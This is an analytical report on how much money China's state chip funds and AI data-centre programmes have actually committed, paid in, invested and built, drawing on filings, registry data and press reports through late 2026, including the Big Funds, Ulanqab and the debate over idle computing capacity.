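Big Fund II registered capital of 204 billion yuan in 2019. Press accounts usually give that figure but not the total its shareholders have paid in or the total it has invested. Shilov's *China starts Big Fund III spending* cites a Bloomberg estimate that the Big Fund managed assets worth about $45 billion in mid-2024. The first two funds had raised about $48 billion between them, according to Lim's figures. The estimate is evidence that shareholders had paid in most of Big Fund II by then only if it excludes unpaid commitments.

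Ownership records don't show how much a fund has paid for its shares. In March 2023, for example, Big Fund II held 29 percent of a company that the chipmaker Hua Hong had set up to build a factory in Wuxi. The stake and the project are real, but a shareholder can own part of a new company before paying for all its shares.

More is known about who promised money to Big Fund III. Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) reports that all 19 investors are state-owned. The table combines the shareholdings TechNode listed with the six large state banks' joint pledge from MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). The last column assumes that every investor pays in equal yearly installments over ten years.

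| Investor | Share of fund | Commitment, billion yuan | Per year, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 17.4% | 60 | 6.0 |
| China Development Bank Capital | 10.5% | 36 | 3.6 |
| Shanghai Guosheng Group | 8.7% | 30 | 3.0 |
| Six large state banks | 33.1% | 114 | 11.4 |
| Ten other investors | 30.2% | 104 | 10.4 |
| Total | 100% | 344 | 34.4 |

China Construction Bank's share is 21.5 billion yuan, or 2.15 billion a year. On this schedule the whole fund would receive slightly less each year than Big Fund I appears to have invested each year, although its headline size is two and a half times that of Big Fund I. But Big Fund I invested its money in less than four years, and if Big Fund III did the same, it would spend about 94 billion a year. A rival planning against the fund should therefore assume roughly 34 to 94 billion yuan a year until better evidence is available.

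The fund could also get its money sooner if the authorities reject its ten-year payment schedule. China Construction Bank warned its shareholders that the schedule would need approval under China's revised company law, which took effect in July 2024 and tightened the deadlines for paying in registered capital.

The bank's announcement also shows that a commitment can stay hidden for months. Its board approved the investment on 30 November 2023, by 15 votes to none. The agreement was still unsigned and the fund did not yet exist, so the bank used an exemption in the stock exchange rules to delay disclosure until 27 May 2024. Although filings can precede the cash by years, this one came six months after the decision. A rival's analysts might still have guessed that the investment was coming, since Reuters had reported on plans for the fund in September 2023.

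鄒 reports in *商业银行首度亮相!六大行出资1140亿元入股大基金三期,业内:资本新规有利银行参与类似业务* that no commercial bank had joined either of the earlier Big Funds. A banking analyst quoted there pointed to new rules that lowered the risk weight on banks' policy-driven shareholdings made with the State Council's special approval. The risk weight determines how much of its own capital a bank must hold against an asset, so a lower one lets the bank make the same investment with less capital. This is a form of state support that does not appear in any budget or fund total. The banks' presence also makes the commitments more credible than those of a poor province, because the banks have the money and the state controls them.

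Lim quotes Linghao Bao, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, who took the fund as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence and said "the size of the fundraising speaks for itself." Signing up six banks and a dozen other investors took effort, but they only promised the money, with a distant deadline. The fund's size is therefore weak evidence of what it can spend this year, though it is good evidence of what Beijing wants.

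Press accounts and the banks' announcements don't show how much of their commitments the finance ministry and the other shareholders have paid. If payments were spread evenly over ten years, the ministry would have paid about 15 billion by now, and all the shareholders together about 87 billion. Analysts should look for the real amounts in the fund's yearly reports to the registry, where Chinese companies are supposed to list what each founding shareholder has paid.

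Big Fund III started operating on 31 December 2024. Shilov, relying on Nikkei, reported that it would begin by investing 93 billion yuan, while Li, in *China's Big Fund Phase 3*, put the starting sum at 160 billion. Both may be right, because the fund invests through separate partnerships, and the smaller figure probably covers one of them and the larger figure two. Both figures are amounts Big Fund III assigned to its own partnerships, not amounts companies received.

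If the AI fund's 60 billion yuan is separate from the 160 billion, Big Fund III had assigned 220 billion yuan, almost two-thirds of its capital, by January 2025. Under an even payment schedule, its shareholders would have paid in only about 21 billion by then. Either they are paying much faster, or the vehicles, like Big Fund III itself, have not yet received all the money promised to them. Adding the headline figures for Big Fund III, the partnerships and the AI fund gives 564 billion yuan, but the shareholders have promised only 344 billion.

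### Following the money into companies

A September 2025 filing by Piotech, a listed maker of chip-making equipment, shows what an outsider can learn about a single Big Fund III investment and how limited that information is. A Piotech subsidiary that makes machines for bonding silicon wafers together, so that chips can be stacked, would raise up to 1.04 billion yuan. Guotou Jixin, one of Big Fund III's partnerships, would pay up to 450 million yuan for a 12.7 percent stake in the subsidiary, according to Piotech's *关于向控股子公司增资暨关联交易的公告* (2025).

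The company registry would record only about 1.9 million yuan of that 450 million as new registered capital, because it excludes the premium paid over the shares' nominal value. Registered capital can therefore understate the cash put into a company by a factor of more than 200. For a fund whose investors pay over ten years, it overstates the cash.

The headline amount also overstated the new money. Piotech was putting in 450 million yuan, but 271 million of that was an existing loan to the subsidiary that it was converting into shares. The subsidiary could gain at most about 769 million yuan in new cash. Separately, an existing shareholder planned to sell part of its stake to other investors for about 186 million yuan at the same valuation, but that money would go to the seller rather than the subsidiary.

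It is harder to judge whether the state overpaid, which would amount to a hidden subsidy. The investors valued the subsidiary at 2.5 billion yuan before the new money, although it had net assets of 55 million yuan at the end of 2024 and recorded no revenue in the first quarter of 2025. The appraiser valued it at 222 million yuan by adding up its assets and at 2.53 billion by forecasting its earnings, and the parties based the price on the forecast. Young technology companies often sell for many times their assets, so the gap doesn't prove a subsidy. Employees were also due to buy shares at the same price, which is mild evidence that insiders thought it fair, although they would pay only later, under an incentive plan.

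The filing is least helpful on timing and on what the money would buy. Investors had to pay within five working days of the deal's conditions being met, but nobody had yet signed the agreement, and the amounts could still change. The subsidiary could use the money for product development, production capacity, daily operations or anything else the investors accepted, so an analyst could only guess how much of the 450 million went to machinery.

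Sometimes the money buys an existing business. In July 2026 Guotou Jixin became a shareholder of Shenyang Zhengxin, whose registered capital rose from 100,000 yuan to about 11.3 million, according to 券商中国's *利好来袭！国家大基金，行动曝光！涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026). The registry entry does not state how much the fund paid. Fuchuang Precision, a component maker, and its co-investors had already put 2.17 billion yuan into a related company to buy control of the owner of Compart, which makes parts that carry gases inside chip-making equipment. Such a purchase may secure a supplier that China needs, but it does not add a factory.

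The following month another Big Fund III vehicle put 950 million yuan into Primarius, a listed maker of chip-design software, at 38.92 yuan a share, as reported in 东方财富网's *9.5亿元！大基金三期投资平台重金入局概伦电子* (2026). The price and date are clear this time, but Primarius was raising the money alongside its purchase of one chip company and part of another, so some of it may go to those companies' former owners.

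The Big Fund's largest recent headline deal involved no new state money. In December 2025 Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's biggest chipmaker, agreed to buy the remaining 49 percent of its Beijing subsidiary, SMIC North, from Big Fund I and four Beijing investment bodies. SMIC valued the stake at 40.6 billion yuan and paid with about 547 million new shares at 74.2 yuan each, according to Caixin's *SMIC Buys Out Chip Unit For $5.8 Billion in Consolidation Push* (2025).

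When the deal closed in June 2026, Big Fund I received 357,343,396 SMIC shares, worth 26.5 billion yuan at the deal price, according to a company notice (中芯国际 [SMIC], 2026). The fund and an affiliate now own 6.8 percent of SMIC, which makes the fund the third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The fund received the shares in exchange for its stake in SMIC North, so the deal did not inject 26.5 billion yuan of new money into SMIC. The fund had already put in cash when it bought into SMIC North, and counting the swap as investment in 2026 would count that money again, at a different price.

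Big Fund I has also been selling. In September 2025 it held 7.37 percent of CECport (中电港), a chip distributor, and announced that it might sell up to 3 percent of the company. It stopped selling when its stake reached 4.999999 percent, according to CECport's *关于持股5%以上股东股份减持至5%以下暨减持计划实施完毕的提示性公告* (2026). It stopped just below 5 percent because shareholders at or above that level have to disclose their trades in much greater detail. Outsiders mostly can't follow what the fund does with its remaining stake. A tally of the Big Funds' purchases that ignores such sales will increasingly overstate how much state money is in the industry.

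### The national AI fund after 21 months

A trade column, 战投观察, estimates that the 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had invested about 5.4 billion yuan by October 2026, but an estimate from a trade column needs checking. Caixin found three direct investments that companies or the fund had disclosed. The fund put 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion into Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation business. It also took part in a funding round for Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, but how much it contributed is not public.

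The two deals with known prices total 2.38 billion yuan, or 4 percent of the fund. The Kling figure is especially reliable because Kuaishou announced it to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The DeepSeek figure is consistent with other reports, since 980 million yuan at the company's valuation of 350 billion would buy 0.28 percent, the stake that 战投观察 lists. Caixin's article does not confirm the remaining 3 billion or so in the column's total, which comes from registry entries and press reports.

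The column found about 16 investments, ten of which appeared in the registry. For several, the column could give the stake but not the price, including 8.95 percent of the security company Chaitin, 3.81 percent of the robot maker Deep Robotics and 0.8 percent of the speech and language company iFlytek. This gap is common in ownership records. Multiplying a stake by the company's latest valuation gives an estimate of the stake's current value, which may be far from what the fund paid.

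The total excludes the AI fund's investment in Moonshot, because the amount is missing, and including it could raise the total substantially. Moonshot's round raised more than $3.5 billion, or roughly 23 billion yuan. The column describes the AI fund as the lead investor, while Caixin reports only that it took part. If the fund supplied a fifth of the round, its share would be about 4.7 billion yuan, raising the total from 5.4 billion to about 10 billion, or 17 percent of the fund. If it supplied a fiftieth, the total would hardly change. An analyst should therefore give the invested share as at least 4 percent, probably 9 percent or more, and possibly much more.

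None of these shares would be alarming this early. The AI fund is 21 months into a 13-year life, or about 13 percent of the way through, so if it had invested 9 percent of its money it would be somewhat behind an even pace. But most investment funds buy early and spend their later years selling, so 9 percent would look slow if it persisted into 2028.

The known deals also suggest that the fund's money matters less to the best-known companies than the fund's size implies. DeepSeek sold the fund a 0.28 percent stake in a round that included other investors, and it could probably have raised the 980 million yuan elsewhere. Having the state as a shareholder may help DeepSeek get permits or customers, but rivals estimating how much more research it can now afford should not attribute much of the increase to the fund.

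### Two other national funds

The China Internet Investment Fund, which received only 30 percent of its planned capital, is the clearest case of a national fund that fell far short. Yet by October 2026 it had invested in 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI, and 36 of the 100 had listed on a stock exchange. In 2018 it led a 600-million-yuan funding round for the speech-recognition company Unisound, which went public seven years later. It also invested early in the robot maker Unitree, which listed in August 2026. A rival that discounted the fund's announced size by 70 percent would have estimated its capital correctly, but might then have given too little attention to the companies it backed. These listings don't show how much the fund contributed to the companies' success, since an investor can also do well by choosing companies that others are eager to finance.

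Counting companies can also lead to double counting. The robotics start-up Galbot appears in the portfolios of the internet fund, the AI fund and a 26-billion-yuan fund run by the state-owned operator China Mobile, so adding up the three funds' AI projects would count it three times.

China Mobile's fund also gives companies help that no fund total includes. The quantum-computing company Arclight Quantum was already supplying China Mobile's cloud business when the fund invested in it, and the two sides then began joint research. An order from a company as large as China Mobile could easily be worth more to a start-up than the money the fund pays for its shares.

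The national venture capital guidance fund has the largest target of all and the shortest record.

| Fund | Start | Target, billion yuan | Raised or registered, billion yuan | Paid in, billion yuan | Invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund I | 2014 | 120 | 138.7 | no separate total | finished in May 2018 |
| Big Fund II | 2019 | not known | 204 | not known | not known |
| Big Fund III | 2024 | not known | 344 | not known | single deals only |
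| China Internet Investment Fund | 2017 | 100 | not known | 30.1 | 100 companies |
| National AI fund | 2025 | not known | 60.06 | not known | at least 2.4 billion, about 5.4 billion traceable |
| National venture fund | 2025 | 1,000 | about 122 | not known | more than 25 deals |

Only two of these funds are old enough and well enough documented to compare with their targets. One raised 116 percent of its target, and the other received 30 percent. Two cases are too few for an average, which would describe neither fund anyway. The difference between them suggests that it is better to consider who a fund's investors are and whether the industry has companies that can absorb the money than to apply one percentage to everything Beijing announces.

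### Factories that were never finished

Project records are more informative than fund filings because they can show whether a factory produced chips. The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), which hoped to compete with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world leader in making chips for other firms. HSMC recruited one of Taiwan's most famous chip engineers and began construction in early 2018. Lim reports that it closed in June 2021 without having produced any chips commercially, after fraud and mismanagement left it with a huge funding shortfall.

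Investment had reached about 15.3 billion yuan of the planned 128 billion, or 12 percent, by the end of 2019, according to figures the local district government published before the collapse. Chinese press reports from 2020 put investment in Dehuai, a chip factory project in the eastern city of Huai'an, at about 4.6 billion yuan of a planned 45 billion, or 10 percent.

These two projects account for 173 billion yuan of announced investment, but only about 20 billion, or 12 percent, was spent. Failed factories like these therefore inflate announced totals by much more than the money they waste. HSMC failed mainly because promised money never arrived, and a rival that had counted its announced 128 billion yuan toward Chinese chip capacity would have made a far larger mistake than Wuhan did. The 12 percent figure is no guide to chip factories in general, because both projects are famous for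 having collapsed. A representative rate would require a list of every factory announced in those years, including the ones that opened without attracting attention.

HSMC is also weak evidence about the Big Funds, though accounts of Chinese chip policy often discuss them together. Lim names the Wuhan government as HSMC's backer. Local officials had the motives described in the previous section, including the desire for credit for a spectacular announcement, and little ability to judge a plan for advanced chips. The national funds invested mostly in companies that already made products.

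Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked group, also failed, but unlike HSMC it had spent the money. It borrowed heavily to buy chip companies and build memory factories, began defaulting on its bonds in late 2020, and entered a court-supervised restructuring in 2021. A consortium of Chinese investors took it over in 2022 in a deal worth about 60 billion yuan. Its most important project, the flash-memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), kept producing throughout, so a rival would have been wrong to read the bankruptcy as the end of China's memory programme.

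In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of the Big Fund's head and of the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Lim reports that prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024. Two months later the government registered a third fund, larger than either of the first two.

A bribe can steer money to a worse company or raise the price the state pays, so the bribery cases are a reason to expect less from each yuan invested, but not to doubt that the money was spent. The published accounts don't give a figure for the loss. Beijing seems to have spread responsibility since then. Shilov reported that Huaxin, which managed the first two funds, would also manage the third. But Piotech's filing shows that a different state firm, SDIC Venture Capital, controls the manager of Guotou Jixin, so at least some of the third fund's money has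 a new manager.

### Companies that turned money into chips

SMIC is the strongest evidence that Big Fund money reached working factories. In 2023 it produced the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phones, a generation of chip that American export controls were supposed to stop it from making. According to Lim, this surprised analysts and the Biden administration. YMTC was on course to challenge the leading American and South Korean memory makers until Washington put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022. Its chips have reportedly gone into Huawei phones since then.

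By industry estimates, SMIC had around 5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and YMTC had about a tenth of flash-memory shipments. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which developed with backing from the city of Hefei, had about 4 percent of sales in DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI servers. These shares are modest after more than a decade of spending, but YMTC and CXMT did not exist when Big Fund I opened.

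It is hard to establish how much of this the funds caused. SMIC was already China's leading chipmaker before 2014, and it also had customers, bank loans and local partners. American export controls helped too. Bao told Lim that they had made Chinese companies "more willing to seek domestic alternatives", which gave chipmakers buyers that no fund could have supplied. SMIC's total chip sales therefore overstate the Big Funds' effect as badly as HSMC's record understates it.

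The industry has also grown large enough that the timing of one fund matters less than it did. The 128 chip companies on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology firms, had combined revenue of more than 360 billion yuan in 2025, up 25 percent in a year, according to Xinhua Finance's *128 Semiconductor Companies on STAR Market Post Combined Revenue* (2026). That is more than Big Fund III's registered capital, and about ten times what the fund would receive each year on an even schedule. The companies can't invest all of this revenue, because most of it goes on costs. If Big Fund III paid out nothing for a year, it would hurt unprofitable equipment makers such as Piotech's subsidiary much more than SMIC, which has its own sales and can raise money on the stock market.

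## AI zones and data centres: what was built and how much is used

Data centres should be easier to check than funds because they are large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Journalists have visited them, and several Chinese agencies publish counts of them. But a count of buildings doesn't show how much computing capacity is in use, because a finished building may have no chips, or have chips but no customers.

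### AI pilot zones and parks

An AI pilot zone is a city or district where the central government encourages local officials to try out AI applications, data rules and support policies. In 2019 the science ministry planned to create about 20 by 2023, and it approved at least 18. The industry ministry has a separate series of zones for applying AI in industry. Cities gain prestige and room to experiment from the title more than they gain central money, so there is usually no central sum to trace.

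AI parks are more concrete. A local government or its development company prepares land, puts up buildings and offers cheap rent or tax relief to companies that move in. The announcements often include numbers. In January 2018, Xinhua reported plans for a 13.8-billion-yuan AI park in Mentougou, a western suburb of Beijing, that would house about 400 companies with a yearly output of 50 billion yuan. Follow-up figures are hard to find, and there seems to be no public national evaluation that compares the pilot zones' promised investment, companies or output with the results.

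Output figures would be weak evidence anyway, because a city can relabel an existing camera factory as an AI company, and a company that moves into a park from across town adds to the park's total but not to the country's. A rival estimating Chinese spending should therefore give a zone's output target almost no weight and look instead for buildings, equipment and tenants.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

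China's planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), announced a separate national programme for data centres, Eastern Data, Western Computing, in 2021. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, the plan was for ten data-centre clusters in eight regions, called hubs, and the NDRC estimated the cost at up to 400 billion yuan. Western centres would take work that can wait, such as storage and model training, while eastern centres would handle requests that need an instant answer.

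Western China has cheaper power and a cooler climate than the east. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, against up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma 2026) points out that the largest clusters are in the regions that waste the most wind and solar power. China's new five-year energy plan treats computing as a source of demand for that power, so Beijing has a reason to keep building in the west even when AI companies would prefer to be near their customers.

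The programme's eight hubs held more than 80 percent of China's AI computing capacity in July 2026, according to 华商韬略's *什么是乌兰察布？* (2026). The hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so this total covers more than the west. The west as a whole had only 32.6 percent in June, according to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary in the business newspaper Yicai. That was still about three times the west's estimated 11 percent share of demand.

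A list of official hubs also leaves out a lot of construction. Shaanxi was not chosen as a hub, but it has built 22 large data centres and three big data parks in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist.

### Ulanqab, from signed contracts to money spent

The best-documented park is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 240 kilometres from Beijing. In 2013 its government agreed with Huawei to build a 1.6-billion-yuan cloud centre with 20,000 servers, according to Economic Information Daily's *内蒙古乌兰察布：向“Token之都”迈进* (2026). By mid-October 2026 the city had signed 109 data-centre projects with a combined computing load of over 25 gigawatts. 华商韬略 puts their total investment at over 500 billion yuan, more than four times the city's yearly economic output.

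Signed totals like these resemble targets, and local reports disagree on Ulanqab's. Economic Information Daily reports more than 7 million racks (the cabinets that hold servers) in signed projects. In the same month, *云起乌兰察布，乘势！* (2026), on a regional government news site, reports more than 5 million. All the data centres operating in China had about 14.5 million standard racks in March, according to 科技四少's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). If the units match, Ulanqab alone has signed for between a third and a half as many.

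A month later, Inner Mongolia Daily's *冬季不停工 乌兰察布算力项目建设忙* (2026) reported the later stages' computing capacity in petaflops (P). One petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second.

| Stage in Ulanqab | Projects | Investment, billion yuan | Power, gigawatts | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, October 2026 | 109 | over 500 | over 25 | not known |
| Approved, November 2026 | 34 | 130.8 | 6.6 | 1.48 million P |
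| Spent on the 30 projects under way | 30 | 30.4 | not known | not known |
| Running, November 2026 | not known | not known | not known | 220,000 P |

The approved projects account for about 26 percent of both the money and the power in the signed projects. Spending is 23 percent of the approved sum and about 6 percent of the signed sum. The 6 percent figure probably understates what the city has built, because the centres that Huawei, Alibaba and Apple opened earlier may be counted among the 109 signed projects but not the 34 approved ones.

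Work had started on 30 of the 34 approved projects by mid-November, and the other four were due to start by the end of the month, according to Inner Mongolia Daily. *乌兰察布72小时，目睹AI时代的工业奇观* (刘 and 李, 2026) reports 22 data centres under construction in one development zone, with nearly 30,000 workers on site. Running capacity rose from 172,000 P in August to 220,000 P in November. The approved projects had spent 15.5 billion yuan in 2026 by mid-November, and at that pace the remaining 100 billion would take almost six years. Spending may speed up, since many projects have only just started. But an executive at Envision, an energy company building one of the largest campuses, expects large-scale delivery only after 2028 because the power supply and other infrastructure need time (腾讯财经, *草原上的“Token工厂”*, 2026).

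The 500 billion yuan also shouldn't be counted as state investment, because most of the well-known companies in Ulanqab are private, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, although state firms such as China Unicom are building there too. The government mainly contributes land, permits, power lines and cheap electricity. Science and Technology Daily's *绿色算力成为核心竞争力* (2026) reports that computing projects there pay 0.32 to 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour and cost 30 to 50 percent less to run than those in the largest eastern cities.

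The approved budget of 130.8 billion yuan may also be too low. It works out at about 20 billion yuan, or $3 billion, per gigawatt, and the chips in an AI data centre usually cost far more than the building. The budget therefore probably leaves out most of the chips, which tenants often buy themselves. An analyst who only discounted the budget for delay could underestimate what the finished centres will cost.

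### How many projects were announced, finished and cancelled

MIT Technology Review (2025) popularised the best-known national counts. According to KZ Consulting, a market research firm, companies and local governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. A state-affiliated industry association reported that at least 150 had opened by the end of 2024. In July 2025 Reuters reported that more than 100 projects had been cancelled over the previous 18 months.

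Details changed as other outlets repeated the numbers. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* credits "state-affiliated sources", which obscures the role of a private research firm. *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, published on a minor website, dates all 500 announcements to 2023, while Sixth Tone places them between late 2023 and early 2024. All three outlets may have repeated one estimate, so an analyst who cites them may not have three independent sources for the 500.

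Three organisations counted the 500 announcements, 150 openings and 100 cancellations, each using its own list and period, so the difference of 250 is not a count of missing data centres. The opening rate of about 30 percent was also measured early. 郭 puts normal construction time at two to three years, so developers weren't due to finish a centre announced in mid-2024 until 2026 or 2027.

More recent figures suggest that much of the boom was real but delayed. China had more than 500 AI data centres in use by June 2026, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to National Data Administration figures in 赛格大道's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). Some of the centres in use predate the boom and others were announced in 2025, so they are not simply the original 500 projects completed. Still, a rival that wrote off every unfinished project at the end of 2024 would probably have missed a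 lot of construction.

Counting centres also gives a room with 500 chips the same weight as a campus with 100,000. Capacity is a better measure, though official figures for it differ too. The industry ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (thousands of petaflops) at the end of June, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The National Data Administration's figure for about the same date is 2,450, which is 12 percent higher.

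### What the idleness figures measure

Estimates of how much of this capacity is in use range from 20 to 71 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. 心智观察所's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) lists five ways the industry uses "utilisation": how many racks hold equipment, how much of the equipment is switched on, how hard the chips are working, how much of that work advances model training, and how much of it earns money.

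| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | Industry ministry, June 2026 | Occupied racks in all kinds of data centre |
| 36.8% | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2025 | Hours of AI chip time used, out of hours supplied |
| About 30% | Inspur's AI research institute | Average use of AI data centres |
| Under 30% | Tencent Cloud manager, 2026 | Chip output compared with rated output |
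| 20–30% | Unnamed sources and operators | Some centres in certain reports, the average in others |
| Up to 80% idle | Chinese news outlets, by March 2025 | Newly built computing resources |

The 71.4 percent figure is the easiest to misuse. Xinhua calls it the "overall utilization rate", but Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* explains that it is a rack occupancy rate. A rack counts as occupied even if its servers are idle, so 71 percent of racks can be occupied while the AI chips run at 30 percent utilization.

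The Tencent Cloud figure has the opposite problem. According to 科技四少, the manager, Zhang Jin, multiplied the chips' average efficiency, about 0.6 of their rating, by their average load, about 0.5 of capacity, to get 0.3. 科技四少 concludes that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on computing is idling. But the 0.6 reflects losses while the chips are working, which every data centre has, so only the 0.5 measures a lack of work. Even well-run clusters commonly reach only about 40 percent of their chips' rated speed when training large models. Zhang's figures are better described as showing that half the capacity lacks work and the other half runs inefficiently.

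The 36.8 percent figure has the clearest arithmetic, with 1.4 billion chip-hours used out of 3.8 billion supplied in 2025. 郭 takes it to mean that more than 60 percent of the nation's AI computing is idle, but it may cover only part of the country's chips, perhaps those for rent, and leave out many that large technology companies own and keep busy. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, while 赛格大道 puts demand for Chinese-made AI chips alone at more than 4.2 million.

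The claim of 80 percent idleness is the weakest. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), summarising MIT Technology Review, attributes it to Chinese news outlets and limits it to newly built computing resources. By mid-2026 a JPMorgan report had turned it into an estimate that up to 80 percent of China's data centres might be idle, which would include ordinary ones that host websites and company records. 心智观察所 rightly objects to mixing ordinary data centres with AI ones. New centres normally open with empty space, so even an accurate figure for them in early 2025 would overstate idleness nationwide.

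The 20 to 30 percent range has spread in a similar way. 心智观察所 attributes it to Reuters sources speaking about some data centres, and The Strategist applies it to the worst western ones. Ferrario's *Chine. Des centres de données vides* (2026) presents it as an estimate by operators of the national average, and adds that a centre needs at least 40 percent to cover its costs. The range is believable for struggling local centres, but there is little basis for applying it to Alibaba.

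Science and Technology Daily described a data centre with about 1,000 chips in a western city. Fewer than half its racks held equipment, and the installed servers were less than 30 percent used. Together, these figures mean the centre was delivering less than 15 percent of what its developers had planned, if the racks were of equal size. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

### Why so many centres lack work

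Some centres are too far from users for the work now available. Developers planned many of them in 2023 and early 2024, when many Chinese companies wanted to train their own models, which can be done far from users. DeepSeek then released a strong model that anyone could adapt cheaply. Sixth Tone, citing the Economic Observer, reports that of the 144 companies that registered language models in 2024, only about a tenth were still investing in large-scale training a year or so later. Demand moved towards inference (running a finished model to answer requests), where delay matters. 郭 reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, whereas the most demanding services need about five.

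Ulanqab has dedicated fibre to Beijing with a one-way delay of 2.1 milliseconds, so distance alone doesn't explain the problem. A western site with poor connections and no large customer nearby has much worse prospects.

Spare capacity is hard to pool because the chips are mixed. According to Ferrario, training a large model requires many processors of the same type, but the idle ones often come from several makers whose software doesn't work together. A company short of computing power therefore can't simply rent the unused chips of ten provinces. 郭 finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are close to full, while most of those with less popular brands stand idle because customers would have to rewrite and test their software.

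Many operators were also new to the business. One project manager in the MIT Technology Review account had been a property contractor until 2023. As early as September 2024, Light Reading's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cited Chinese reports that operators lacked the skills for complex AI work and had overestimated demand.

Lotus Holdings, China's largest producer of the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, started renting out computing power. It reported that its equipment was running at nearly 90 percent of capacity and ordered several thousand more graphics cards in December 2025. Several customers then ended their contracts, and in July 2026 the new cards were still in their boxes, according to Ferrario. Customers typically rent for one year, while owners expect to take about eight years to recover their costs. A centre that is busy when its owner announces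 an expansion can therefore be half empty by the time the equipment arrives.

Some projects had little need for customers. MIT Technology Review describes developers who used data-centre plans to get land, loans and subsidised electricity. Local officials had their own reasons to approve these projects. According to 赛格大道, governments judge projects by investment, racks and petaflops, whereas companies care about chip-hours sold and the cost of serving a model. An official can therefore meet every target with a centre that no company wants. Ferrario recounts that the state-run magazine Banyuetan found three centres in one central province with six times the computing capacity needed for expected local demand.

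These causes need different remedies. More demand for AI will fill a well-equipped centre that opened too early, but it may do little for a centre with unpopular chips and nothing for a project whose developer only wanted the land.

### Is the capacity still idle in late 2026?

Daily use of Chinese models rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025, and passed 140 trillion in March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures in Economic Information Daily. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write.

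The good capacity has filled up. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that hardly any cards in its cloud servers were idle, 赛格大道 reports. 郭 reports that China Mobile's revenue from AI computing rose 130 percent in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's rose 95 percent. Some advanced chips that owners had written down over five years were worth 70 percent of their original price, a sign of scarcity.

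But local and lower-grade capacity was still idle. In July, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) described shortages of advanced computing alongside unused mid-tier and lower-tier capacity. In October, 郭 put the use of most state-owned and western centres with around 1,000 chips at 25 to 45 percent, compared with 60 to 85 percent for the best centres of that size. So not all of the capacity that was idle in 2024 has come into use, and a national average now hides large differences between centres.

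Officials have been warning about this for some time. According to The Strategist, Xi Jinping asked at a high-level Party meeting whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Beijing has restated that data centres should be at least 60 percent used, and that cities whose existing centres are less than 50 percent used should not get new large ones. In June 2026, Banyuetan published an article titled *算力供给：短缺与闲置并存* ("Computing power supply: shortage and idleness coexist"). Xi warned against disorderly expansion again on a visit to Inner Mongolia in October, according to Radar Digital.

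The latest warning came on 25 November in Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Its article, *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026), criticises local governments for rushing to secure land and resources as a way into the industry, and for buying chips blindly. It reports that investment companies owned by local governments bought low-end and mid-range chips that can't keep up with large models. Centres without customers could leave these companies with long-term debt and even cause financial risk. A Party newspaper has little reason to exaggerate waste in an industry the Party favours, so the article is good evidence that the problem persists. The article also expects the industry to keep growing and calls for the market to play the decisive role, so it isn't evidence of a retreat.

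Local governments have kept announcing projects. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 authorities in Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, presented a plan to invest 100 billion yuan in a computing park on a barren island by 2030. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre with 15,000 petaflops. A rival should count Jiashan's first phase as existing capacity, but wait for evidence before counting Shatian's park. The same caution applies to national announcements, such as the two-trillion-yuan data-centre plan.

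### Unbuilt, idle and unsuitable capacity

Reports of "empty data centres" conflate three problems that have different consequences for a rival. Developers may never build a centre, may build one that nobody uses, or may build one that is busy with work that has little to do with advanced AI.

Unbuilt capacity adds no computing power yet, so a rival can leave it out of its current count. Most of the 25 gigawatts that Ulanqab has signed is still unbuilt.

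Idle capacity is harder to dismiss, since the state has already paid for it and could use it later. Sixth Tone compares it to the American fibre-optic cables that lay mostly unused after the dot-com crash but later carried Google and Netflix traffic. The comparison works for buildings and grid connections, which last for decades, but is less convincing for chips. 科技四少 warns that some equipment may lose its value within two years, although the resale prices 郭 reports suggest the best chips last much longer. A reasonable estimate would keep most of the value of an idle building with a large power supply and write down unpopular chips heavily.

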